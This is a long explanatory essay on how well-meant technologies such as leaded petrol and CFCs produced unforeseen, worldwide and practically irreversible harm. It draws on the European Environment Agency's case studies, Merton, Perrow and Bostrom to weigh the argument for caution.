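# The road-to-hell problem: good intentions, irreversible consequences and the limits of foresight about powerful technologies

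## What is the road-to-hell problem?

The proverb "the road to hell is paved with good intentions" has two common readings. In the first, people resolve to do good but never do it; an English collection of 1670 has an early form, "Hell is full of good meanings and wishes". In the second, people act on their good intentions and the results are bad. In the 1970s, for example, people brought Asian carp to the United States to control algae in enclosed waters. Within ten years the fish had escaped and spread through the Mississippi river system.

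The road-to-hell problem is named after the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions, read as a warning that well-meant actions can have bad results. People who mean well can introduce a powerful technology whose worst effects are unforeseen, global and irreversible. The name is not an established term, and the problem has no founding text. Different parts of the argument come from sociologists who study unintended consequences, economists who study irreversible decisions, philosophers who write on the ethics of risk, and researchers who study threats to humanity's survival.

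### Three conditions

A case belongs to the problem when it meets three conditions:

1. The people who act mean well.
2. At the time of the choice, nobody can reliably foresee the decisive effects.
3. Those effects are global, and nobody can undo them.

The condition on intent excludes terrorism, sabotage and fraud, but it covers a company that wants to make money and honestly believes its product is safe. Intentions can change, so a firm that meant well at launch may no longer meet the condition if it fights the evidence after the first warnings. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), which draws on 34 case studies of hazards and responses to them, reports that in virtually all the cases reviewed, industries saw profit in continuing with potentially harmful products.

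The word "reliably" is needed because someone has often warned of the effect in advance. Andy Stirling, who researches scientific advice to governments, recalls in *Keep It Complex* (2010) that halogenated hydrocarbons, the family that includes CFCs, seemed inert but turned out to interfere with the ozone layer. Official assessments did not at first list this as a possible risk, but dissenters raised it. An effect is not reliably foreseeable if the people deciding cannot yet tell the correct warning from the mistaken ones.

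"Nobody can undo them" has a strict sense and a practical one. Some losses, such as death, are impossible to reverse. People could in principle reverse other effects, but doing so would take so many resources or so much time that the harm would come first. For example, a gas that lingers in the atmosphere for decades will go on acting after factories stop making it. Stopping a technology and reversing its effects are therefore separate tasks, and Stirling wants advisers to ask both how reversible the effects of a path are and how flexible the industrial and institutional commitments to it are.

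Three invented cases show how the conditions work.

A town builds a bridge that collapses under a crowd. The builders meant well, and the case may also meet the condition on foresight if the bridge failed through a kind of vibration that no engineer had described. But the harm is local. The deaths are irreversible for the victims and their families, while the town can rebuild and engineers elsewhere can change their rules.

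Suppose a company sells a new painkiller in a hundred countries. Its trial of 4,000 patients showed nothing wrong, and doctors find only after years of wide use that the drug damages the heart of one patient in 20,000. The company could hardly have known, because at that rate a trial of 4,000 people has about an 82% chance of containing no case at all. This example has good intent, poor foresight and global reach, but it lacks irreversibility on the same scale, since regulators withdraw the drug and new injuries stop. Withdrawal can also come too late to help the people already exposed. The European Environment Agency cites the example of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women, where the damage appeared in the next generation.

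In a hypothetical case, government biologists release a virus that makes mice infertile, to end mouse plagues in grain country. They choose it because it spreads by itself. In the wild it mutates, crosses oceans and begins to sterilise other rodents on every continent. This case meets all three conditions. The biologists mean well, no caged trial could have covered what the virus does in billions of wild hosts, and once loose it spreads without anyone deciding to use it again. Eradication is possible in principle, since people eradicated smallpox, but that took a worldwide campaign and came after the disease had already killed many people. If the mouse virus had stayed on one island, the case would have failed the test of global reach.

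The mouse virus is close to a real accident. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes how Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mouse populations produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. That virus does not affect people.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Foresight can fail in more than one way. The economist Frank Knight, in 1921, separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Later writers added ignorance. In the usage adopted here:

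- **Risk** means known outcomes with known probabilities. The biologists can count what share of caged mice the virus sterilises.
- **Uncertainty** means known outcomes with unknown probabilities. They can ask whether the virus will jump to another species, but they have no sound figure for the chance.
- **Ignorance** means outcomes nobody has thought of. No example is possible in advance, because anyone who could name the outcome would no longer be ignorant of it.

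Stirling adds ambiguity, where experts disagree about which options and harms to compare. He complains that advisers treat all of these as risk because officials like a single number. He cites 63 studies of the costs that energy technologies impose through damage to health and the environment, a field he calls one of the most mature in quantitative risk assessment. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, but results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude, and a minister could have used them to defend almost any ranking of the technologies. Estimates varied this much even for coal plants and reactors with decades of operation behind them, so there is little reason to expect better for a technology with no record.

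Bostrom is more willing to use numbers. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines probability as the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available, which allows a rough figure even without statistics. His example is a cave that may hold a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you even if it is empty, and you should stay out when the expected harm of entering exceeds the expected benefit. This approach works well for uncertainty but less well for ignorance, since the visitor at least knows what a lion is. Stirling and Bostrom both deny that the lack of a measured probability implies there is no danger, and the argument for caution depends only on their agreement about that.

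Unintended effects also differ from unforeseen ones. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy does not intend the patient's hair to fall out, but expects it. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton listed the causes of "unanticipated" consequences, a word he chose deliberately, though later usage blurred it with "unintended". An unanticipated consequence is an effect of a deliberate action that the person acting did not expect. It can be good, as when aspirin, which people took for pain, also turned out to help prevent heart attacks. People can weigh a bad side effect against the benefits before they act only if they expect it.

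People can also foresee a disaster and still fail to avoid it. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. Such failures can be as deadly as disasters nobody foresaw, but preventing them depends more on better politics than on better foresight.

### When the first error is final

The worst outcome that could meet the three conditions is an existential catastrophe, an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys most of its future prospects. Bostrom arrived at the idea by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. He classifies the thinning of the ozone layer as global and endurable, along with a hypothetical Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity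 could eventually recover from it. He reserves the term "existential" for risks that are global and terminal.

His 2013 paper divides these into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early. It may survive but stagnate permanently, never coming near the level of productivity and control over nature that it could have reached. It may reach that level in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Or it may reach that level with good prospects and later ruin them. The road-to-hell problem also includes harms that humanity would very probably survive, such as the global and practically irreversible harm of a virus that sterilised the world's wild rodents.

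To explain why extinction differs in kind from a very large disaster, Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because only the war without survivors would prevent all future human history, on a planet that may stay habitable for another billion years. Readers who give no weight to people not yet born will find this less persuasive, though they can still object to the deaths of everyone alive.

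Extinction also rules out the usual way of dealing with danger, which is to learn from experience. People learned about poisonous foods, epidemics, car accidents and reactor failures by suffering them, then limited the damage and did better next time. When a new type of bridge collapses, engineers can study the wreck and build safer ones, but nobody would be left to learn from a technology that killed everyone. Bostrom concludes that trial and error is unworkable for existential risks, and that societies must act before the event and accept the moral and economic burdens of doing so.

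He acknowledges in a footnote that some existential risks come in milder versions. Small meteor impacts, for example, help astronomers estimate the chance of a large one. Most of the serious risks, he says, have no precedent. Small trials of a technology can provide some of the missing evidence, but only about effects that show up at small scale.

Bostrom asks for "foresight to anticipate new types of threats" in place of trial and error, but people in a road-to-hell case lack that foresight. His own list of ways the world might end includes an entry for "something unforeseen", which nobody can prepare for specifically. If people can neither learn from the error nor predict it, they can only take general measures: moving in smaller steps, keeping the means to stop, and taking more time.

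### The argument for caution

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who introduce powerful new technologies will miss some of the important effects.
2. Some of the effects they miss will be ones that nobody can reverse.
3. Some of those missed, irreversible effects would harm everyone.
4. Waiting, or going slowly, improves the odds at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, people should go slowly.

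The first three premises are deliberately nested because the argument needs a single effect that is missed, irreversible and worldwide. If the premises showed only that people miss some effects and that some effects are irreversible, the missed effects might all be minor and the irreversible ones all well known.

Premise 1 has the most evidence. The European Environment Agency judges from its case studies that the capacity to foresee and forestall disasters "appears to be limited", especially when powerful interests oppose action. Part of the reason is that little research money goes into looking for hazards. By the agency's figures, hazard research received only about 3% of a €28.5 billion European Union research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over two decades. The agency chose its cases for what they could teach about early warnings, so they show that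 people miss important effects but not how often.

Premise 2 is easy to defend for substances that persist and organisms that breed, but Premise 3 is harder, at least in its extreme form. Bostrom supports it on the general ground that as human powers grow, so does the scale of their consequences, intended and unintended. He adds that humanity's long survival is evidence about long-standing dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, but little evidence about dangers that people have only just begun to create. No past case of human extinction by technology can confirm the premise, because no one would have survived to observe it.

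Steve Fuller, a sociologist writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, disagrees with Bostrom's starting point. He thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it, and he objects to treating risk only as a threat when radical change also creates opportunities. His first point is plausible, but it weakens premise 3 only to a limited extent, because the permanent loss of a large part of humanity would harm the whole world by any ordinary standard. His second point bears on premise 4.

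Premise 4 is the most disputed. It makes two claims, that time makes things safer and that the added safety is worth what is lost by waiting, and either could be false. Time helps only if people use it to learn something, and a pause spent studying the wrong questions would leave them no better informed. Some effects also appear only once a technology is in wide use, when it is hard to change. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

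Delaying a technology can also do great harm. Suppose a new technology would save 100,000 lives a year, and another year of testing would reduce the chance that it kills everyone by one in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, waiting the year would save 800,000 lives in expectation and lose the 100,000 that the technology would have saved. If testing reduced the chance by only one in 100,000, the expected saving would fall to 80,000 lives, and waiting would do more harm than good. The right decision depends on the size of the reduction, which nobody can measure for an effect that nobody has thought of.

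Counting future generations can strengthen the case for waiting or the case against it. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 human lives of normal length could still be lived on Earth, and with that many lives at stake, waiting is clearly better in both versions of the example. But the same lives count against waiting whenever delay adds to the danger, for instance by holding back a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic able to end civilization. Bostrom also mentions a stable world regime that blocks further technological change as a form of permanent stagnation. By his classification, a pause that turned into such a regime would be an existential catastrophe, even if its founders meant well.

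## How often have well-meant technologies done wide harm, and were there warnings?

The first premise of the argument for caution is that people who introduce powerful technologies will miss some of the important effects. Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors in the 1920s, is a common example because he led the development of both leaded petrol and CFCs. People all over the world used both products before governments banned them. Experts warned about leaded petrol within a few years of its invention, but more than forty years passed before anyone suspected that CFCs could harm the atmosphere.

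### Leaded petrol

In early car engines, the fuel often ignited too soon, which made a knocking noise, wasted power and damaged the engine. In 1921 Midgley's team found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Sales began in 1923 under the brand name "Ethyl", which left out the word "lead".

People already knew lead was a poison. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, trace knowledge of its effects on the nervous system back to Roman times, and France, Belgium and Austria began restricting indoor lead paint in 1909. Midgley had suffered from lead poisoning himself, as Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) points out. In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died. More than 300 workers fell ill across all the plants that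 made it. New York City banned leaded petrol for over three years, and many states and other cities banned it for shorter periods.

In 1925 the producers stopped making the additive for more than nine months, and the US Surgeon General called a one-day conference on it. Many experts there warned that lead from exhaust fumes would damage public health. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be running on leaded petrol before the public noticed. Industry executives replied that there was no alternative. William Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history* calls that claim false. Alcohol, for example, also reduced knocking.

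After the conference a committee of experts spent a few months examining drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. According to Kovarik, fifty years passed before any challenge from scientists, courts or regulators had an effect. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and most of Europe had followed by 2005. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

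The best evidence that leaded petrol was a major source of lead in people's bodies came from its phase-out. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, reports that average blood-lead levels in the United States fell from 1976, closely tracking the decline in the use of lead in petrol. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben combined blood-lead surveys with records of petrol use. They estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or 2.6 points each on average. They did not measure these losses directly, but calculated them from other studies of how much a given level of lead lowers a child's score. Some of the lead came from paint and pipes.

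### CFCs

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. General Motors owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire and wanted a safer gas. In 1928 Midgley's team proposed a CFC, a compound of carbon, fluorine and chlorine that does not burn and is barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated it to chemists in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams.

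CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up over many years into the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

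The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

Midgley could not have looked this up. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical account of how the ozone layer forms in 1930, two years after the team had chosen its refrigerant, and chemists did not describe chlorine's part in destroying it until the 1970s. James Lovelock, who first detected CFCs in the air over the open ocean, wrote in 1973 that they presented "no conceivable hazard", by which he meant direct effects at the tiny concentrations he had measured.

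In 1974 Molina and Rowland warned of a gradual thinning of ozone around the world, but they did not predict the worst effect, the hole over Antarctica. In 1985 British Antarctic Survey scientists reported that ozone over their station in the Antarctic spring had fallen by about a third. Researchers traced the extra loss to reactions, left out of earlier models, on the surfaces of icy clouds. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, name man-made substances as the main cause of the hole.

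Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate of 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, so the treaty slowed global warming as well.

The damage is taking much longer to repair than the treaty took to negotiate. The official 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to new research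 described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s. The full version of the next official assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. According to WMO (2026), the greatest ozone loss in 2025 was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, told The Pulse of NH that the same weather would have made the hole one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at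 the peak they reached in 2000.

If the projected dates for the Antarctic hold, the ozone layer will recover about 140 years after Midgley's team chose its refrigerant, a delay that makes the damage irreversible in practice.

### Were the intentions good?

Midgley's team had good intentions when it developed CFCs. It was replacing gases that killed people and had no reason to think about the stratosphere. The manufacturers' behaviour is harder to excuse after 1974, when they had a warning. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory for years and did not commit to ending production until 1988.

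Leaded petrol also solved a real problem, and its makers may at first have believed that exhaust fumes contained too little lead to hurt anyone. The committee's short study gave that belief some support in 1926. But the makers had seen their own workers die and had heard the warnings, and they told the public that no alternative existed. Their good faith becomes harder to believe with each decade that they funded the research and kept selling leaded petrol.

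Of the two, only CFCs meet all three conditions of the road-to-hell problem, and only until 1974. Leaded petrol fails the condition on foresight, because experts predicted the harm and the people in charge overrode them. Preventing a similar case would require independent research and regulators willing to act on it. Neither would have stopped CFCs in 1930, because no expert had yet foreseen the harm.

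The Carnegie Council compares the rapid deployment of AI tools to that of leaded petrol. This comparison supports acting on warnings experts have already given. CFCs are the closer precedent for harms that nobody has yet thought of.

Governments agreed a treaty on CFCs 13 years after the first scientific warning, while leaded petrol stayed on sale for 96 years after the 1925 conference. This difference is surprising if, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, worldwide damage is harder to deal with than local damage because it requires countries to cooperate. He counts CFCs as worldwide and leaded petrol as local. Mokyr may still be right in general, since CFCs had few producers, who could see substitutes coming, and the ozone hole over Antarctica was easy to show on a map.

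### *Late lessons from early warnings*

Two cases cannot show which kind of failure is more common. The European Environment Agency published a larger collection in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The first volume had 14 case studies covering 1896 to 2000. *Twelve late lessons* explains that the volume's editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, and what regulators and others then did or failed to do. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added new cases, including leaded petrol.

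Most of the cases in both volumes resemble lead more than CFCs. They are what the European Environment Agency calls false negatives, where an early warning existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface to the first volume, which concludes that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

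That finding weakens the support these cases give to premise 1. They are strong evidence that societies fail to prevent serious harm, but in most of them somebody had foreseen the harm. A defender of the premise can reply that a warning is easy to recognise once it has come true. In 1925 officials had to decide whether Henderson was right without knowing what later blood tests would show, and they had no doubt heard other alarming predictions that proved wrong. Judging how much trust warnings deserve would require knowing how many were wrong.

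### The 88 alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume's editors also looked for false alarms by inviting industry representatives to send examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none that they thought suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner did a more thorough search, described in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

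They counted a case as a real false alarm only if it passed two tests. First, a government must have acted on the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. A decision to do more research did not count. Second, later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. To judge the evidence they turned first to international scientific panels, then to national bodies, and to individual journal articles only if neither had reviewed the question. The chapter lists its verdict on every case, and the verdicts add up as follows:

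| Verdict | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | Evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at one harm and ignored others | 7 | Nuclear power |
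| Risk-risk trade-off | Acting against one risk can create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | A government acted and the risk proved unreal | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the 28 real risks is the destruction of the ozone layer, which a book of 1994 had dismissed as a scare.

The four false alarms have little in common. The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism appears not to apply to humans. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of food irradiation for many years, although a 1981 World Health Organization review found the method safe. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned in force, but it did not.

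The fourth case is the swine flu vaccination of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

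Only two of the four cases, saccharin and food irradiation, involve a government restricting a technology that turned out to be safe. In the swine flu case, the government rushed to give a new vaccine to millions of healthy people. Hansen and Tickner conclude from this case that anyone introducing something on a large scale should be especially careful about unknown effects.

The four false alarms among the 88 cases, or 4.5%, are weaker evidence against the critics of regulation than they first appear. The 32 undecided cases cannot count as false alarms until scientists are confident that there is no harm, which can take decades. If all 32 proved harmless, and governments had acted on every one of them, the share would rise to 41%. The count also leaves out alarms on which no government acted, some of which did harm. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated during the MMR scare,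 for example, though no regulator ever restricted the vaccine.

Some of the verdicts are also disputable. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring MSG as a real risk, but the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

A major strength of the study is that most of its cases came from critics who wanted to prove that governments overreact. They had every reason to choose their best examples, yet at least 28 of those were real dangers. The fact that a risk has been called a scare is therefore poor evidence that it is imaginary. But the 88 cases are a sample of disputed alarms, so they can't be used to work out what share of all warnings come true, or how much society loses when regulators are too careful. That loss depends on the size of the mistakes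 as well as their number.

### Can anyone work out a rate?

Nobody can calculate how often well-meant technologies do wide harm, because nobody has a complete list of the harmful ones or of all technologies. The European Environment Agency's 34 cases would be about 3% of 1,000 important innovations but 0.03% of 100,000, and the agency did not pick them at random.

Disasters are also easier to remember than successes, and unexpected benefits attract less attention than unexpected harms. Iodised salt is one large example. In 1924, the year of the refinery deaths, American companies started adding iodine to table salt because health officials wanted to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. Decades later, the economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared military records of Americans born before and after the change, in places with more and less natural iodine. They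 concluded that iodised salt had raised IQ by roughly 15 points in the quarter of the population that had been most short of iodine. They also linked it to a rise in deaths from thyroid disease, mainly among older people.

Mokyr guesses that most unexpected effects of technology are probably negative, but he gives no count, and some of his examples did good as well as harm. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, accounted for half the nutrients in the world's crops by 2000. It also led to "dead zones" in coastal waters, which nobody suspected until much later. He concludes that people have usually fixed such problems with better technology.

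Other errors make the past look safer than it was. Some harms may still be undiscovered, as the harm from CFCs was in 1970. A list of disasters also leaves out near misses. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine in place of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, which industry did not know when it chose chlorine. Crutzen thought the bromine compounds would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

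There are too few known cases to estimate precisely how often technologies do this kind of harm. Suppose CFCs are the only case in the past hundred years of an effect that was unforeseen, worldwide and practically irreversible. If such cases occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one in 4,000 years to about one in 18 years. Counting two more cases, such as fertiliser and fossil fuels, would give a range from about one in 160 years to about one in 11. A steady rate is doubtful, because people now introduce more new substances and machines, and spread them faster, than they did in 1928.

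History does show that such a case can happen, because it happened with a product that careful people had chosen for its safety.

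## Why are the effects of a new technology hard to foresee?

The most obvious reason people fail to foresee a technology's effects is missing knowledge. Midgley's team could not have foreseen what CFCs would do to ozone, because chemists had not yet worked out the reactions. Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, lists four more reasons: error, a focus on immediate interests, basic values, and predictions that change the outcome.

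### Merton's five causes

Early work with X-rays is an example of ignorance. From 1896 Clarence Dally, an assistant to Thomas Edison, tested X-ray tubes by holding his hands in the beam. Nobody knew then that X-rays cause cancer, and Dally died of it in 1904.

Error means reasoning badly from what people do know. Merton thought a common mistake is to assume that a method that worked before will work again. By the 1930s engineers had spent decades making suspension bridges longer and more slender. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which continued the trend, opened in July 1940 and twisted apart four months later in a wind of about 40 miles an hour.

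People can miss a technology's other effects when they want its immediate result so badly that they do not look for them. Around 1950, farmers began feeding antibiotics to livestock because small doses made the animals grow faster. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, had warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill bacteria could make them resistant. The European Union did not completely ban feeding antibiotics to livestock to speed growth until 2006.

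Basic values have a similar effect when people think an action is right whatever its consequences, because they then have little reason to study the harms. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, expressed this view in a 2016 internal memo, writing that anything that connected more people was good, even if terrorists used the company's tools to plan an attack. When the memo leaked in 2018, he said he had never agreed with it and had wanted to start a debate.

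The last cause is that people react to predictions. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored the year as two digits and might fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments repaired their systems, and very little went wrong. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article by the sociologist Charles Perrow, says the repairs apparently prevented a worldwide accident. The warning looked foolish afterwards partly because people had acted on it.

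More research can only partly remove ignorance. Merton pointed out that study takes time and energy, that people often have to act before they know enough, and that some results depend on too many small circumstances for anyone to predict. Research can also correct an error if someone checks the right assumption in time, but a professor was still testing models of the Tacoma bridge when it fell. Research does much less to counter the influence of interests and values, because people who have the facts may still ignore them. It also can't stop people from reacting to a forecast, and they may change their behaviour more when the forecast is more convincing.

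### Complexity and tight coupling

Even when engineers understand every part of a machine, the parts may interact in unexpected ways. Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and someone had left the valves on the backup supply closed. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel suggested that it had shut.

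According to Perrow, three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of them separately. But together they produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

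Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties of a system. In a complex system, parts affect each other outside the planned sequence of steps. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a fault in the first can affect the second. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little slack, so people have no time to work out what is happening or to find a substitute for the failed part.

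A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can understand how it fails. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in ways nobody expected and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it is an inherent possibility of the system, even if it is rare.

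Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety precautions can create new types of accident by making a system more complex. At Three Mile Island, one of the four things that failed was a newly installed safety device.

Testing each part of a system is not enough, because the combinations of parts can far outnumber the parts themselves. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three, so a system with 20 parts has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Counting all groups of two or more, it has 1,048,555 possible combinations.

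Suppose a technology has 20 parts, and each part, pair and triple has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of having a serious hidden fault. The chance of at least one fault is about 2% among the parts, 17% among the pairs and 68% among the triples. Engineers who tested each part perfectly on its own would remove only the 2% risk.

This example makes testing look harder than it often is. In many machines most parts never affect each other, and a single test can cover many combinations. In 2004 Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo looked at failures in several kinds of software and found none that required more than six conditions at once. Testers can use that result to keep the number of tests manageable.

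Designers can only test combinations of things on their list, but a technology in use also interacts with things they left off. In 1980 an oil crew drilling in Lake Peigneur, Louisiana, broke into a salt mine under the lake bed. The lake drained into the mine in seven hours, though nobody died. *Normal Accidents* explains that the people running the separate operations did not understand how the operations affected each other and did not communicate well enough to find out.

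Perrow's theory does not explain most disasters. He accepts that the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India all came from large, avoidable mistakes. According to a rival school, high reliability theory, training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep dangerous systems safe. Scott Sagan compared both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and, by Perrow's account, found high reliability theory weaker.

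Bhopal also shows why a good safety record can mislead. The leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They killed fewer people because of differences in conditions such as the direction of the wind or the number of people nearby. A manager who looked only at the death toll from the American releases would have thought the plants much safer than they were.

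Perrow's theory is less useful for understanding worldwide harm. In 2000, many small computer systems failed but the failures did not spread, which reassured Perrow. He concluded that his theory suits single systems, such as a power plant, and that the links between systems are often loose. A failure can do harm everywhere only if something carries it, such as the atmosphere, a living thing that reproduces, or a network that connects machines directly.

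### Effects of scale and changed behaviour

Some effects arise only once a technology is large or common. American power companies took their reactor design from the navy, which had used it in small reactors. Perrow says the companies enlarged it to an unsafe size to produce cheaper electricity. The navy's experience could not show how the larger reactors would behave.

In *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), the historian Edward Tenner collects cases of "revenge effects", in which a technology works against its intended purpose. Air conditioners, for example, cool a room or a train by pumping heat into the street or onto the platform. The heat from one machine is too small to notice, but the heat from many can warm a city enough to make people want more air conditioning. In 2014 Francisco Salamanca and colleagues simulated summer weather in Phoenix, Arizona, and found that air conditioning raised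 night-time temperatures by more than 1°C in some parts of the city.

Other revenge effects come from changes in behaviour. Hard helmets protected American football players from skull fractures, but players who felt safer began to tackle with their heads, and some broke their necks. Stiffer ski boots prevented many broken ankles, but knee injuries became more common. Engineers can test in a laboratory how well a helmet absorbs a blow, but they can't easily test how people will play after several seasons of wearing one.

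Football's rule-makers banned head-first tackling in 1976, and paralysing neck injuries soon became much rarer. They could act because the injuries were visible and a new rule could prevent more of them. If a technology's effect took decades to appear and continued after people stopped using it, regulators would not see it early on, and a later ban would not stop it.

An organisation with no experience at a large scale may be tempted to pretend otherwise. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown and for protecting Americans in an all-out nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" because they relied on unrealistic assumptions and on what had happened in minor incidents.

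### How accurate are technology forecasts?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright sorted these forecasts into nine fields and counted one as correct if assessors judged that the innovation had arrived in time. Fewer than half were correct overall. In computing and communications about 80% were correct, but in every other field fewer than half were. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its basic components kept getting better and cheaper at a steady rate.

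In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues examined a larger collection of technology forecasts. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods or used numerical methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were better at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so shifting them all by a few years would not have corrected them.

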